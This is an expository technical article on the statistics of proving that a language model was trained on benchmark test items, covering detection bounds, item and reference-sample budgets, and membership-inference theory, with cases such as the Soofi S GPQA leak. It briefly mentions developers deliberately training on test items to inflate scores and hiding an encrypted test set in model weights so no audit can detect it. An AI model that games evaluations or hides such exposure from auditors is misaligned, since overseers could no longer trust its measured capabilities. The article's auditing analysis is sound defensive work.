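# Statistical limits on proving that a model was trained on evaluation data

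## What an auditor has to show

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a language model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. People use benchmark scores to rank models and decide which one to deploy, but the scores are informative only if the model has to work out the answers. A developer can search its own training data for the test, but most developers keep that data secret, so an outside auditor usually has to rely on the text the model generates or the probabilities it assigns to text. The auditor needs statistics to determine how strong that evidence can be.

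Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having the answer key beforehand. The marks alone can't show which student had the key. Contamination makes a benchmark score hard to interpret in the same way, because the score may reflect ability, earlier contact with the answers, or both.

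### How test items get into training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, where benchmarks are also published. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes by which benchmark items enter training data. Scrapers pick up the benchmark's own files from public repositories, as well as blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that repeat the questions. Later in training, developers fine-tune the model on collections of questions and answers, some of which contain benchmark items. Some developers also include test items deliberately to get a higher score.

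Developers will find it hard to keep evaluation data out of training text scraped from the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) notes that answers leak onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. Copies of a new benchmark also spread quickly to other repositories, forums and derived datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), so a developer who excludes the original file may still take in a copy. Some benchmarks are made from material that was already public. The 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from bugs that volunteers had already fixed in open-source projects, and many developers train models on the code of such projects.

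A collection of questions and answers can include test questions by accident. This happened during the pretraining of Soofi S, before any fine-tuning. Soofi S is an open model with about 30 billion parameters from a German research consortium. The consortium wanted reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks in its training data, but its collection also contained reworded test questions from GPQA, a science benchmark. GPQA has no practice questions, and its entire test set is labelled "train" by default on the hosting site Hugging Face. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it included the test questions. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*, nobody noticed during training because the GPQA score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 points without any sudden jump, much as scores on other tests did. Outsiders later found the questions by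 reading the training data, which the consortium had published.

A model can also get information about the answers without training on the test items. Angulo and colleagues use "direct contamination" for cases where the item itself is in the training data, whether verbatim, paraphrased or translated. They distinguish this from four other cases: the data contains the documents the item's author relied on; the data postdates an event that the item asks the model to predict; the data contains so many similar items that the template is familiar; or the model finds the answer during the test run, for instance by searching the web. Statistical tests for contamination mostly target the direct kind.

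### Four claims

The charge that a developer "trained on the test" can mean any of the following:

1. A particular item was in the training data.
2. Some fraction of the benchmark was in the training data.
3. The score overstates what the model can do.
4. The developer put the items there on purpose.

Recitation is the usual evidence for the first claim. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about every task in the benchmark, over 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce, for certain tasks, the original human-written fix or details of the problem statement. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identifier. One weakness is that GPT-5 had the correct fix in front of it while asking, so OpenAI used another model to check that the questions had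 not given too much away. With that caveat, a long and unusual string that matches word for word is strong evidence about that one item, though the string could have come from the projects' public histories, which also contain the fixes. OpenAI concluded that all the models had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions, but this does not establish how many of the 500 they had trained on.

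The second claim concerns α, the fraction of benchmark items that were exposed, meaning that they were in the training data. Anyone with the training data can estimate α by counting these items. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of the 450 items in a logic test (38.9%) shared a run of 13 consecutive words with the training pool. The test and the training data came from the same source, which the developers had assumed was for evaluation only. Word matching misses paraphrases, so the true α could be higher.

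An auditor cannot tell from α alone how much a score is inflated. In the same logic test, removing the overlapping items changed the scores of the different model versions by anything from 0.7 to 22.2 points. Some of that change may come from the removed items being easier or harder than the rest, but the range is far too wide for a single correction. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, tested the effect of exposure directly. Each of Singh's programming tasks offers four choices, and a private table determines which is right, so a model that has never had the table can only guess and scores about 25%. Singh fine-tuned two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the two versions on every task. Exposure raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B by 3.2 points on database queries and 7.2 on Python tasks. For the larger Gemma 4 31B, the gains were 10.7 and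 4.3. The training data contained the answer to every task in the exposed condition, with each record repeated 32 times, yet the best accuracy was only 35.7%. The size of these gains depends on Singh's training settings and does not carry over to other models, but the results show that a score can be only modestly inflated even when every item was exposed.

A score can also mislead when no test item was in the training data. After Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, rumours spread that the company had trained it on test sets. A Meta vice president called this "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. Yann LeCun, the company's departing chief AI scientist, later said in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for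 different benchmarks. These statements could both be true, in which case even a perfect contamination test would have found nothing, although the scores were misleading.

Testing a model is even less able to show intent, because a given text has the same effect on the weights whether an engineer or a scraper put it there. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. A footnote in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that an old snapshot of the company's own code was "accidentally included" in the training data. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's in-house test, though the footnote says the "exact impact is unclear". Cursor therefore admits exposure and denies intent, but cannot measure how much the score was inflated. The mathematics of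 auditing deals mainly with exposure and inflation.

### Contamination as a hypothesis test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) frames the problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the developer did not train the model on the test set. Formally, this means that the model is statistically independent of the test set. The auditor computes a number from the model's behaviour and rejects the null hypothesis if it is extreme enough.

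The false-positive rate is the chance that the test flags a model whose developer did not train on the items. The auditor sets a ceiling for it in advance, often 5%. Power is the chance that the test detects contamination when it is present. The p-value is the chance, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below the ceiling. Oren and colleagues, like most textbooks, write α for the ceiling, but *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses τ for the ceiling and α for the exposed fraction.

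None of these numbers is the probability that a flagged model is contaminated. Take a detector that flags 5% of clean models and 60% of contaminated ones, and suppose that 1 model in 10 is contaminated. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Of the 105 flags, 60 (about 57%) are correct. The other 43% fall on clean models, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%, because clean models outnumber contaminated ones nine to one. The share of correct flags would rise to 92% if half of all models were contaminated, and fall to about 11% if 1 in 100 were. An auditor therefore needs a very low false-positive rate to support an accusation. At 1% instead of 5%, with the same power and 1 model in 10 contaminated, 87% of flags would be correct. The example also assumes that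 the false-positive rate is known, but it is hard to establish for a real benchmark because nobody has a copy of the model that differs only in never having trained on the items.

The "not flagged" column includes 40 of the 100 contaminated models. A pass lowers the chance that a model is contaminated from 10% to about 4.5%, but an auditor cannot calculate this without knowing the test's power, which is 60% here. As Shihab and colleagues point out, a detector can return "no evidence" because the benchmark is clean or because the audit is weak. Oren and colleagues' test missed contamination that they had introduced themselves in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Three test sets had each appeared once in its training data, and their p-values were 0.16, 0.48 and 0.46, far from significant.

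In extreme cases, exposure may leave no trace in the behaviour that the auditor can observe, and then no test can detect it, however many items the benchmark has. Oren and colleagues give the example of a developer who hides an encrypted copy of the test set in the model's weights. The model then depends on the test set, but an auditor would have almost no chance of finding out, even with access to the weights.

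### What the auditor can observe

Most tests rely on the way language models handle probability. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, or in logarithms, which are easier to work with, the sum:

log p(text) = Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

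Training adjusts the weights to raise this sum for the training text, so a text that was in the training data tends to get a higher probability than it otherwise would have. Small increases in each token's probability can produce a large increase for the whole text. If a model gives each of the 20 tokens in a question a probability of 0.5, the whole question has a probability of about one in a million. If each token has a probability of 0.6 instead, the whole question has a probability of about one in 27,000, which is nearly forty times as high.

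An auditor has to show that the model gives the evaluation text a higher probability than it would have without training on that text. A raw probability proves little without something to compare it to, because any competent model gives a high probability to a stock phrase or a simple sentence, whether or not that exact sentence was in its training data, and a strange sentence may get a low probability even after the model has trained on it.

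Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The signal from a single text is often weak, so dataset inference pools the signals from many texts to test whether the model was trained on a whole dataset. Benchmarks are well suited to this because they contain hundreds or thousands of items.

What the auditor can measure depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor sees only generated text, which was all that OpenAI's recitation test needed. Gray-box access adds the model's token probabilities, but not its weights. White-box access adds the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes on the way to its output. Oren and colleagues have "black box" in their title, but their test needs the log-probability of any text the auditor submits, so it requires gray-box access as defined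 here and does not work on a service that returns only text. An auditor who has the training corpus itself can search it directly.

### Items, reference samples and queries

An auditor can run short of three different things, and a plentiful supply of one does not make up for a lack of another.

An auditor can test only as many items as the benchmark contains. SWE-bench Verified has 500, and an item added now could not have been in last year's training data as part of the benchmark. If only a small fraction of the items were exposed, the auditor may need more items than the benchmark has.

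Reference samples are texts of the same kind as the test items that are known not to be in the training data. They show how the model behaves on such texts when it has not trained on them. With too few reference samples, the result is imprecise even if there are many test items. In the approximation that Shihab and colleagues use, an audit with m test items and n₀ reference samples is about as precise as one with 1/(1/m + 1/n₀) test items and exact knowledge of the clean average. An audit with 500 test items and 250 reference samples is therefore about as precise as one with 167 test items and a known clean average. Shihab and colleagues note that an outside auditor of a closed model generally cannot get such samples at all.

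Queries are the individual requests to the model, and they cost money and take time. More queries per item measure that item more precisely, which helps when the auditor sees only generated text and has to estimate from repeated answers what a probability would show directly. However, asking the same question a thousand times still provides evidence about only one item. Shihab and colleagues therefore treat everything the auditor learns from one item, including all repeated answers and rewordings, as a single observation, because counting the answers separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Singh follows the same rule in *LeakScale*, where each version of a model answered each of the 1,024 Python tasks 16 times. This produced 16,384 answers per version, but the error bars are based on the 1,024 tasks.

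## The lower bound on how many test items must be checked

The number of items an auditor has to check depends on how many were exposed and on how much exposure changes the model's behaviour. Shihab and colleagues combine the two in a formula for the minimum number, which applies to every possible test. The derivation uses little more than averages and variances.

### A benchmark as a mixture

The auditor puts each item to the model and records an outcome. This can be a single number, such as the log-probability of the question, or something richer, such as twenty sampled answers. Outcomes follow a distribution P0 for unexposed items and P1 for exposed ones. If a fraction α of the benchmark was exposed and the auditor picks an item at random, its outcome follows the mixture

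Qα = (1 − α)P0 + αP1

On a clean benchmark α is zero, so every outcome follows P0. The auditor has to tell Qα from P0 using m items.

Suppose a model answers 50% of unexposed questions correctly and 60% of exposed ones. If a tenth of the benchmark was exposed, overall accuracy is 51%. The auditor therefore has to detect a one-point increase in overall accuracy, even though exposure raises accuracy on the exposed questions by ten points.

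Separability, ρ, measures how far P1 is from P0. Let r(y) = P1(y)/P0(y), the number of times likelier an outcome y is for an exposed item than for an unexposed one. Then

ρ² = the average of (r − 1)² over unexposed items

Statisticians call this the chi-square divergence of P1 from P0. For a yes/no outcome, it is the squared difference between the two rates, divided by the variance of the outcome on unexposed items. In the example, it is (0.6 − 0.5)²/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.04, so ρ is 0.2. The value of ρ depends on the model, how the items got into the training data, what the auditor asks, and whether the auditor sees probabilities or only text.

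### From one item to the whole benchmark

An outcome y is Qα(y)/P0(y) times as likely on the contaminated benchmark as on a clean one. Substituting the mixture into this ratio, L, gives

L = 1 + α(r − 1)

On a clean benchmark r averages 1, because summing P0(y) × P1(y)/P0(y) over all outcomes gives the total probability under P1. L therefore also averages 1, and its variance, α²ρ², is the chi-square divergence of one item's outcome from the clean distribution. In the accuracy example this is 0.1² × 0.04 = 0.0004, and the yes/no formula gives the same value for 51% against 50%.

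With m independent items, the ratio for the whole audit is the product of the m separate ratios. The average of L² is 1 + α²ρ² (the variance plus the squared mean), and for independent items the average of a product is the product of the averages. The square of the whole ratio therefore averages (1 + α²ρ²)^m, and the chi-square divergence of the whole audit is

(1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1

A test is a rule for flagging results. Their total probability is the false-positive rate on a clean benchmark and the power on a contaminated one. The gap between the two is widest for the rule that flags exactly those results whose ratio is above 1. For that rule, the gap is half the ratio's average distance from 1, because the distances above and below 1 balance and the rule collects only those above. An average distance from the mean is never larger than the standard deviation, so for any test

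power − false-positive rate ≤ ½ √((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1)

The chance of missing the contamination is 1 minus the power, so the two error rates add up to at least 1 minus the right-hand side. Flagging models at random gives error rates that add up to 1, and no test can reduce that sum by more than the right-hand side.

When α²ρ² is small, (1 + α²ρ²)^m is very close to e^(mα²ρ²). The exponent is the square of α·ρ·√m, so detectability depends on that product. If the product is near zero, no test does noticeably better than guessing. An auditor who wants to detect an exposed fraction half as large needs four times as many items.

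For a benchmark of 1,000 items with α = 0.05, ρ = 0.3 and a false-positive ceiling τ of 5%, α²ρ² is 0.000225, and 1.000225 to the power 1,000 is about 1.252. Half the square root of 0.252 is 0.25, so no test can have power above about 30%. For 80% power, the right-hand side must reach 0.75, so m must be at least about 1.18/(αρ)². That is about 5,240 items here, more than ten times the number in SWE-bench Verified.

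### When ρ is zero or infinite

The exposed fraction and the number of items do not by themselves guarantee that an audit can detect exposure. If exposure leaves no observable trace, P1 equals P0, ρ is zero, and the error rates add up to 1 for any m. An auditor who knows nothing about P0 is no better off, because a clean model might have produced the same outcomes. The common claim that a benchmark of m items can reveal exposed fractions down to roughly 1/√m therefore holds only if ρ stays roughly constant. Shihab and colleagues also warn against deriving a limit from the model's capacity to memorise, because that would require a further theorem about how much training can change the model's behaviour.

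At the other extreme, exposed items may sometimes produce an outcome that is impossible for unexposed ones. Then ρ is infinite and the bound no longer restricts anything, because a single such outcome proves contamination. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) handles this case by separating these outcomes from the rest and flagging the data if any of these outcomes occurs.

Suppose that 5% of items were exposed and that each exposed item has a 10% chance of producing an outcome that would be impossible without exposure. A randomly chosen item then has a 0.5% chance of producing such an outcome, and checking 322 items gives an 80% chance of seeing at least one, with no false positives. The number of items needed now grows as 1/α instead of 1/α². Reciting a long random string from the test comes close to this case, since a model that never trained on the string has almost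 no chance of guessing it.

### The best possible test

The bound on power might be far above what any real test can achieve. To find out, Shihab and colleagues construct the most powerful test for large benchmarks with a small exposed fraction. The auditor computes r for each item's outcome Yi and adds up the differences from 1:

Z = (1/(ρ√m)) × Σ (r(Yi) − 1)

On a clean benchmark, Z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is approximately normal for large m. On an exposed item, r exceeds 1 by ρ² on average, so contamination raises the expected sum by mαρ² and the mean of Z by α·ρ·√m. Flagging the model when Z exceeds 1.645 gives a false-positive rate of about 5%. The auditor needs to know P0 and P1 exactly to run this test, but does not need to know α. This analysis also assumes that ρ is finite and that extremely large values of r are rare.

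| α·ρ·√m | Upper limit on power from the bound | Power of the best test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 13% |
| 1 | 71% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 44% |
| 2 | 100% | 64% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 80% |

In the example with 1,000 items, α·ρ·√m is 0.47. The best test has a power of about 12%, compared with the upper limit of 30%, and would need about 27,500 items to reach 80%. The figure of 5,240 is therefore a valid lower bound, but it is about five times too low to use for planning. Both figures grow by the same factor when α or ρ shrinks.

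### Item budgets for real detectors

Nobody knows r exactly for a real model. Existing detectors give each item a score, such as the average log-probability of its tokens, and the auditor can compare the benchmark's average score with the average for clean items. The efficacy of a score is

efficacy = |mean on exposed items − mean on unexposed items| / standard deviation on unexposed items

Efficacy cannot exceed ρ. The gap between the two means equals the average, over unexposed items, of (r − 1) times the score's deviation from its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most ρ times the score's standard deviation. Efficacy equals ρ only if the score is a linear function of r.

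If a fraction α of the items was exposed, the benchmark's average score moves by α times the gap. The standard error of an average over m items is the standard deviation divided by √m, so the average moves by α·efficacy·√m standard errors. For a 5% false-positive rate, the auditor flags a model whose average is more than 1.645 standard errors from the clean value. For 80% power, the expected shift has to be about 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The two numbers add up to 2.486, which gives the item budget:

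m ≈ (2.486/(α·efficacy))²

With α = 0.1 and an efficacy of 0.5, this comes to (2.486/0.05)², or about 2,470 items. Turned round, the formula gives the smallest exposed fraction that an audit can detect with 80% power. Shihab and colleagues tabulate it for several benchmark sizes:

| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | none | 79% | 35% |
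| 0.25 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

"None" means the audit would lack power even if the developer had trained on every item. With 500 items and an efficacy of 0.5, about 111 items must be exposed for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the exposure.

These figures assume that the auditor knows the clean average exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it, the example requires 4,940 test items and 4,940 reference samples instead of 2,470 test items. With only 250 reference samples, an audit at this efficacy cannot reach 80% power for any exposed fraction below about 31%, however long the benchmark is.

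Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random exposed item above a random unexposed one, with ties counting half. AUROC can be a poor guide to the number of items needed. Suppose one detector flags items the model answers correctly, which it does for 50% of unexposed items and 60% of exposed ones. Another flags items the model recites word for word, which it does for 0.1% of unexposed items and 10% of exposed ones. Both detectors have an AUROC of about 0.55, but their efficacies are 0.2 and 3.1. With a tenth of the benchmark exposed, the formula gives about 15,450 items for the first detector and 63 for the second.

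However, 63 items are too few. The formula assumes that the average score is normally distributed, which is a bad approximation when 63 clean items produce only 0.06 recitations on average. If an auditor checked 63 items and flagged the model after a single recitation, the test would have about 50% power and a 6% false-positive rate. Requiring two recitations would take about 275 items to reach 80% power, with a false-positive rate of about 3%. The formula also underestimated the number of items needed in Shihab and colleagues' own trials on small models, and they recommend simulating the planned test instead.

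Putting a lower limit on α takes even more items than showing that some contamination exists. Shihab and colleagues derive such a limit for any score between 0 and 1 that the auditor fixes in advance, with no assumption about how the scores are distributed. In models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, they measured gaps of 0.11 to 0.26 between the average scores of exposed and unexposed items. With gaps of that size and α = 0.1, the auditor needs about 14,000 to 79,000 test items, and as many clean ones, before the lower limit rises above zero.

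### When the exposed items are fixed but unknown

So far, each item has had an independent chance α of being exposed. A real benchmark has a fixed list of m items, and a particular k of them were in the training data. The auditor can check all m items but does not know which k were exposed.

Shihab and colleagues show that this hardly changes the result. They average the chance of missing the contamination over every possible set of k items. In the bound, (1 + α²ρ²)^m then gives way to the average of (1 + ρ²)^J, where J is the number of items that two randomly chosen sets of size k have in common. This average is at most

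(1 + kρ²/m)^k

With 50 exposed items out of 1,000 and ρ = 0.3, it is 1.0045^50, or about 1.252, so the upper limit on power is again about 30%. This limit applies to the average power over all sets, so the power for at least one set is no higher. For weak signals, the limit depends on kρ/√m, which equals αρ√m when k = αm.

The test is more powerful when the auditor knows which items to check. If the auditor had good reason in advance to suspect exactly those 50 items, the audit could ignore the other 950. Then α would be 1 and m would be 50, so α·ρ·√m would rise from 0.47 to 2.1. By the normal approximation, the power of the best test would rise from about 12% to about 68%. The auditor has to choose the items before seeing the results, because choosing the most suspicious-looking ones afterwards would produce false positives.

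### Repeated and adaptive questions

Since all the answers to one item count as a single observation, repeating a question can increase ρ but not m, and usually only up to a point. Suppose that exposure raises an item's score by 0.3, that clean items differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1, and that the randomness of a single answer adds an error with a standard deviation of 2. With a tenth of the benchmark exposed, the item budget is as follows:

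| Answers per item | Efficacy | Items needed | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 34,300 | 34,300 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 8,600 | 137,000 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 6,870 | Unlimited |

Repeating a question averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but some clean questions are easier than others, and repetition doesn't remove that difference. Sixteen answers per item are worth collecting if items are scarce and queries are plentiful. If new items are available, asking about each one once is more efficient.

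An auditor can also choose each question in the light of earlier answers. Shihab and colleagues derive a bound for such adaptive audits, provided that each round uses a new item and the auditor never returns to an old one. For this they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because it adds up over rounds even when each round depends on the previous ones. If the question in round t has separability of at most ρt, then

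power − false-positive rate ≤ √(½ Σ ln(1 + α²ρt²))

Adaptive questioning can increase the sum by letting the auditor choose prompts with a higher ρt. This saves many items if some prompts reveal much more than others, but few if every available prompt has the same separability. With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.3, the minimum for 80% power is about 5,000 items with adaptive questioning and 5,240 with questions fixed in advance. The small difference comes from the inequalities in the two proofs.

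Another strategy is to return to suspicious items, which helps a great deal in some problems. Castro (2012), in *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation*, considers a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, that an investigator can measure only with noise. If the investigator chooses each measurement after seeing the previous ones, s nonzero entries are reliably detectable once each is larger than √(2/s), however long the list is. But for some natural classes of sparse signals, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (2011), even the best adaptive scheme leaves the investigator unsure where the nonzero entries are. An auditor who returns to an item faces the limit in the table above, because further queries reduce the noise in the answers but not the natural variation between items.

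### The older theory of sparse mixtures

Statisticians studied this problem long before anyone audited a language model. Cai and Wu trace it to Dobrushin, who asked when an observer can tell that one of many radio channels is carrying a signal. *Some problems of hypothesis testing leading to infinitely divisible distributions* (Ingster, 1998) worked out the exact detection boundary for normally distributed data in which a small fraction of the observations has a higher mean.

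In Ingster's setting there are n observations, of which a fraction n^(−b) is shifted upwards by √(2s·ln n) standard deviations. The exponent b lies between ½ and 1, so fewer than √n observations are shifted. For large n, detection is possible if

- s > b − ½, when b is at most ¾
- s > (1 − √(1 − b))², when b is above ¾

The condition for b up to ¾ agrees with the α·ρ·√m rule. For a normal shift of this size, ρ is roughly n^s, so α·ρ·√n is roughly n^(s − b + ½), which grows with n exactly when s is greater than b − ½. When b is above ¾, detection needs a stronger signal than the rule requires. The bound on power still holds there, but no test comes close to it, because ρ is large mainly due to outcomes so extreme that the n observations will probably not include one.

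When so few items are exposed, the number of unusually high scores is better evidence than the average score. If 40 of 10,000 items were exposed (b = 0.6), Ingster's condition puts the threshold at a shift of about 1.36 standard deviations per exposed item, which moves the overall average by only about half a standard error.

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) describes a test that looks for this kind of evidence. It builds on John Tukey's story of a psychologist who was proud of 11 significant results at the 5% level until a colleague pointed out that 250 tests would produce 12.5 by chance. The test compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance at many significance levels, and uses the largest standardised excess. For large n, it succeeds wherever the likelihood-ratio test would, without the investigator having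 to know the fraction of shifted observations or the size of the shift. To apply it, an auditor would need a p-value for every item, and so would need to know accurately how often clean items produce extreme scores, which is harder to establish than the clean average.

Cai and Wu extended the boundary and the test's optimality well beyond normally distributed data. They note that averages can work well once more than about √n observations are shifted. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) considers outcomes consisting of several numbers, which are common in audits, and describes it as unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to them.

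Shihab, Akter and Sharma's contribution, published in August 2026, was to treat ρ as a property of an audit. They claim no new boundary of this kind. The auditor can estimate a lower limit for ρ from control items before testing the suspect benchmark. An auditor who finds nothing can then state which exposed fractions the audit would probably have detected.

### What the bound assumes

The derivation assumes that the items are independent, so rewordings of one question together count as one item towards m. The items can differ in separability. If item i has separability ρi, the sum of the ρi² replaces mρ² in the weak-signal limit.

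The statistical model also assumes that training on some items does not change the trained model's behaviour on the others. This can fail if the trained model learns a benchmark's format or typical reasoning from exposed items, which also raises its scores on unexposed items. If the auditor uses those unexposed items as controls, part of the effect cancels out and the audit loses power. Shihab and colleagues check for this by comparing scores on clean control items between contaminated and clean training runs, which requires the ability to train the model.

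Above all, the clean controls must match the test items in everything except exposure. One check is to train a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their text alone. If it succeeds, a difference in the audited model's scores may reflect the texts themselves. In the audit with 2,470 items, contamination shifts the average score by 0.05 standard deviations. If the test items are easier than the controls by the same amount, the auditor will flag a clean model 80% of the time. Checking more items raises this false positive rate, because it reduces the random error but not the mismatch.

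## How much an auditor must know about the underlying data

The most powerful test in the previous section works only if the auditor knows exactly how the model behaves on unexposed items. In practice, auditors must estimate this from reference samples drawn from the same population as the test items. Geneticists first worked out how many reference samples such a test needs.

### From DNA mixtures to membership tests

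*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) describes a way to tell whether a particular person's DNA is in a mixture from many people. The method uses about 500,000 positions in the genome where people commonly differ. Suppose a genetic variant has a frequency of 30% in a reference population and 31% in the mixture, and the person has two copies of it. The person's frequency is then 100%, which is 70 points from the reference population and 69 from the mixture. The one-point difference is slight evidence that the person is in the mixture. By adding up such differences over all positions, Homer and colleagues could identify people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

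The same calculation works on the variant frequencies that medical studies used to publish about their patients, so anyone with a person's genome could find out whether that person was in the patient group. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by restricting access to these statistics.

Homer and colleagues' test requires reference people of the same ancestry as the mixture, and enough of them. Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, calculated how many. With n people in the mixture and R reference people, the strength of the evidence is approximately

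(independent positions / n) × R/(R + n)

For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, an investigator with unlimited reference people needs about six positions per person in the mixture. An investigator with only as many reference people as there are people in the mixture needs about twelve. Without reference people, the test has almost no power.

A reference group that is too small can also produce false accusations. Visscher and Hill simulated a mixture of 1,000 people with 100 reference people and 50,000 positions. Homer and colleagues' statistic wrongly placed 99.4% of absent people in the mixture, although the intended false-positive rate was 5%. Averages over 100 people are noisier than averages over 1,000, so an absent person usually appears closer to the mixture than to the reference group. Visscher and Hill's own test allows for this noise, and in the same simulation it had a false-positive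 rate of 6.5% and a power of 69%. A reference group from a different population also biases the result towards placing people in the mixture.

*Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool* (Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues, 2009) used likelihood ratios to put an upper bound on how well any method can detect an individual in a pool of genomic data. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013) proved how many records an algorithm needs to answer many questions about a dataset accurately while protecting each record. The proof relied on a membership attack by someone who knows the population's frequencies very accurately.

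*Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2015) combined the two lines of work in a test that needs only one reference sample. Each person's data consists of d attributes coded as +1 or −1, and a study publishes an approximate average for each attribute. The attacker multiplies each of the target's attributes by its published average and sums the results, then does the same for a reference person. The attacker flags the target if the first sum exceeds the second by more than √(8d·ln(1/δ)), where δ is an upper bound on the false-positive rate.

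If neither person was in the study, the two sums have the same distribution however the study computed its averages, so the attacker can control false positives without knowing the method. This only requires that the target and the reference person be independent draws from the same population, with attributes that are independent of one another. However, a test with one reference person needs about n² attributes to detect anyone, while a test with exact averages and about n reference people needs only about n.

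### The game and the dimension threshold

Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, used one of the simplest learning problems in statistics to prove that an attacker sometimes needs many more reference samples than there are training records. Earlier results had suggested that this never happens.

The training data consists of n records, each a list of d numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The covariance describes how widely the data vary in each direction and which numbers rise and fall together. The "model" is an estimate of the mean, which the algorithm computes by averaging the records and adding noise:

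μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Xᵢ + ηZ

The noise Z has the same covariance as the data, so η is the size of the added error relative to the natural spread of a single record. Haghifam and colleagues write ρ for η.

The attacker receives μ̂, R reference samples and a target record X. The target is either a random training record (IN) or a fresh draw from the same population (OUT), and the attacker has to say which. An attack succeeds if it answers IN for at most 49% of fresh records and at least 51% of training records. This is barely better than guessing, so a proof that no attack can meet this threshold also rules out more accurate attacks.

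An attacker who knows μ and Σ exactly can use the optimal score:

(X − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ̂ − μ)

The score is high when the target and the estimate deviate from the mean in the same direction. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the data vary widely, because agreement there is often a coincidence. For a fresh record, the score averages zero and has a standard deviation of about √(d(1/n + η²)). A training record makes up 1/n of the average, which raises its own expected score to d/n. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the strength of the signal in standard deviations:

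√(d/(n + n²η²))

The signal reaches one standard deviation when d = n + n²η², which is the dimension threshold up to a constant factor. The n comes from the randomness of the other training records, and n²η² comes from the added noise. Haghifam and colleagues also show that power minus the false-positive rate cannot exceed the ratio of signal to standard deviation, so an attack fails when d is far below the threshold, even if the attacker knows everything about the population.

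For n = 10,000 and η = 0.1, the threshold is 1.01 million dimensions (10,000 + 1,000,000). If the records had only 10,100 dimensions, the ratio would be 0.1, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate could have at most 15% power.

### When the attacker has to learn the population

Suppose first that the attacker knows the covariance but has to estimate the mean. Haghifam and colleagues prove that the attack then needs about n + n²η² + n²/R dimensions. In the example, ignoring constant factors, this gives:

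| Reference samples (R) | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 million |
| 100 | 2.01 million |
| 10,000 | 1.02 million |
| Unlimited | 1.01 million |

An attacker near the threshold needs about n or 1/η² reference samples, whichever is smaller. That is 100 in the example, far fewer than the 10,000 training records. Dwork and colleagues had already found an attack that needs only about that many.

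If the attacker does not know the covariance either, the requirement rises to about n + n²η² reference samples. In the example, this is 1.01 million, roughly 100 times the size of the training set. Increasing the dimension d can no longer bring the requirement below this level.

To prove this, Haghifam and colleagues construct populations whose data vary enormously in k randomly chosen directions and little in all others. If an attacker cannot identify those k directions, large coincidental agreements in them hide the small contribution of a single training record. Even with some extra help that the proof allows the attacker, R reference samples identify only R of the high-variance directions and R of the others. The directions that remain hidden contribute almost no evidence, and the 2R identified ones improve on guessing by at most 2√(R/(n + n²η²)), so R must be comparable to the threshold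 before the attacker can do much better than guessing.

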